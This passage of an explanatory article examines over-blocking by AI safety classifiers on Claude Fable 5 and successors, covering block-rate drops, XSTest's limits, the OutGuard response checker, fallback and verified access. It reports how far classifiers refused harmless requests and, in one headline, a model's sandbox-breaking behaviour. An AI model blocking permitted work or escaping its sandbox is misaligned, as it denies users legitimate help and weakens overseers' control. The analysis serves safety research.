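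If the requests that the update stopped flagging were harmless, as Anthropic's description implies, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms by the company's new standard. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of how often Fable 5's biology flags were wrong. The figure is consistent with the launch policy, which covered most of biology.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the update still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. A virologist may therefore have gained nothing from a change that greatly helped a student asking about protein.

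Newer models kept the same general design. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity requests fell back less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, lists extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity like those of its predecessor. Opus 5.5 also has cyber safeguards, which Anthropic switched off for one test.

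Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early results, blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Programmers were therefore probably being blocked more often than biologists by then.

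Blocks can fall because a check raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more harmful requests, although Le Goff equates fewer blocks with fewer false alarms in the headline. Suppose the old check blocked 1,000 requests, 900 of them harmless, and the new one blocks 450, a 55% drop. If the new check still blocks all 100 harmful requests, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 350, or 61%. If it blocks only 50 of them, false alarms have fallen by 56% and it misses 50 more harmful requests. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would rule out the second case, but the 55% drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm that.

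### What over-refusal tests measure

Researchers usually measure false alarms with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, from 2024, is one of the best known. A typical prompt asks how to kill a computer process. The score is the share of these prompts that the model refuses.

The test is useful for finding checks that rely on vocabulary. Like other benchmarks, it is a poor guide to how often a product will interrupt its users, because all its prompts are difficult cases and only 250 of them are harmless.

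XSTest would also have missed the best-known false alarm of the Fable 5 launch, "What is protein?", because the question doesn't sound dangerous. A check that flags a whole subject can block such a question even if it interprets every word correctly. XSTest's prompts also don't resemble the requests that professionals make. A toxicologist may need information that could help a poisoner, and people who agree that the process-killing question is harmless may disagree about the toxicologist's request.

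XSTest also tests each prompt in isolation, so it can't detect a flag caused by a file that an agent opened 140 steps into a task. It counts every false alarm as one error, whether the result is a refused trivia question or a ruined day's work.

The results also depend on which part of the product researchers test. The Anthropic system card reports very low over-refusal in areas such as its general usage policy and user wellbeing, while the company admitted that Fable 5's classifiers were stricter than it would like. Both can be true because the first finding concerns how the model responds to a prompt, and a user whose request the classifier has diverted never sees how the model would have responded.

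### Judging the answer instead of the question

A check based only on the prompt can't take the model's answer into account. It will block dangerous questions that the model would have declined anyway, and sensitive ones that the model would have answered safely. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that checking only the prompt is the root cause of over-refusal. They built a check called OutGuard for models that accept images as well as text.

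OutGuard reads the protected model's hidden states. To train it, Li and Zhan sorted responses into four kinds: answers to harmless requests, refusals of harmful ones, replies to harmful requests that warn the user about the law or the danger, and harmful answers. Only the last kind counts as unsafe. For each layer of the model, a small classifier weights each token's hidden state, adds up the results and classifies the sum as safe or unsafe. OutGuard then takes a vote among the classifiers that did well on validation data.

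The table compares OutGuard with two versions of an earlier detector, LoD. LoD's developers released the first version, and Li and Zhan made the second by retraining LoD with OutGuard's labels and training data. "Blocked" is the share of harmless cases that the check blocked, and "missed" is the share of harmful ones it let through.

| Protected model | Check | Blocked | Missed | Refused on XSTest |
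|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD | 62.5% | 0.3% | 88.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD, retrained | 11.2% | 9.5% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD | 63.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD, retrained | 13.0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | OutGuard | 6.3% | 1.2% | 63.2% |

Retraining LoD accounted for most of the improvement. With LLaVA, it cut LoD's rate of wrongful blocks by 51 percentage points, and OutGuard's rate was less than four points below the retrained LoD's. That supports the argument for labeling answers instead of questions, though some of the gain must come from training on data similar to the test. On two unfamiliar test sets, retraining lowered LoD's rate with LLaVA from 82.2% to 27.9%, and OutGuard's rate was 20.8%.

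OutGuard's results in the last column are much less encouraging. It did better than every rival on XSTest but still refused about six in ten harmless prompts. The training data may explain this. Its harmless requests are ordinary questions about pictures, and its alarming requests are answered with a refusal, a warning or harmful content. The data probably included few alarming questions with helpful, harmless answers, which are what XSTest calls for. Li and Zhan also had to generate an image for each prompt because the original test has only text, and the images may have made some prompts seem more harmful.

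Moving the check from the prompt to the response therefore isn't enough unless the training data also includes frightening questions with harmless answers.

### Fallback, notices and appeals

False alarms still happen with fallback, but each one does less harm. Anthropic calls an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than a refusal, which is plainly true for a question like "What is protein?" that either model can answer. Users lose more when the task is harder. Someone who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 had already failed at the task is sent back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic hasn't reported how often users found the second model's answer good enough, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

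Fallback would help most in long-running agents, but developers who build them on the API have to switch it on or write their own.

Fallback differs from the hidden safeguard of June because it notifies the user. The notice lets users check an important answer elsewhere and lets researchers leave affected answers out of a benchmark. The category in an API refusal also lets a developer count flags by subject. But a category such as "cyber" doesn't identify the sentence or file that caused the flag, and a more exact reason would help an attacker as much as an honest programmer.

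Appeals could help correct a check, but Anthropic's launch post describes no way to contest a single flag. The company keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. This reduces business customers' privacy even if the check never flags them, although Anthropic logs human access and says it won't train new models on the data. In November, Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send in their session IDs, which is closer to a bug report than to an appeal. An appeal decided the next day would come too late for an agent that stopped overnight, but it could still improve the classifier for other people.

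### Verified access for professionals

Verifying users lets a company learn who is making a request, which it can't determine from the text alone. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry checks but with the cyber checks still on. Removing only one set of checks for each group limits what a dishonest or careless participant could do.

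By November, the company had expanded both arrangements. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply through two verification programs. According to Help Net Security, enterprise customers outside the cyber program can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. This lets them use the model for one defensive purpose without having open access to it.

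Verified access spares virologists the false alarms that the August retuning did not fix. But Anthropic hasn't published how many applicants it accepts or how long they wait, and the programs are for organizations. An independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a patient trying to understand a biopsy report has no professional role to verify. Both still depend on how well Anthropic tunes the checks for people without verified access.
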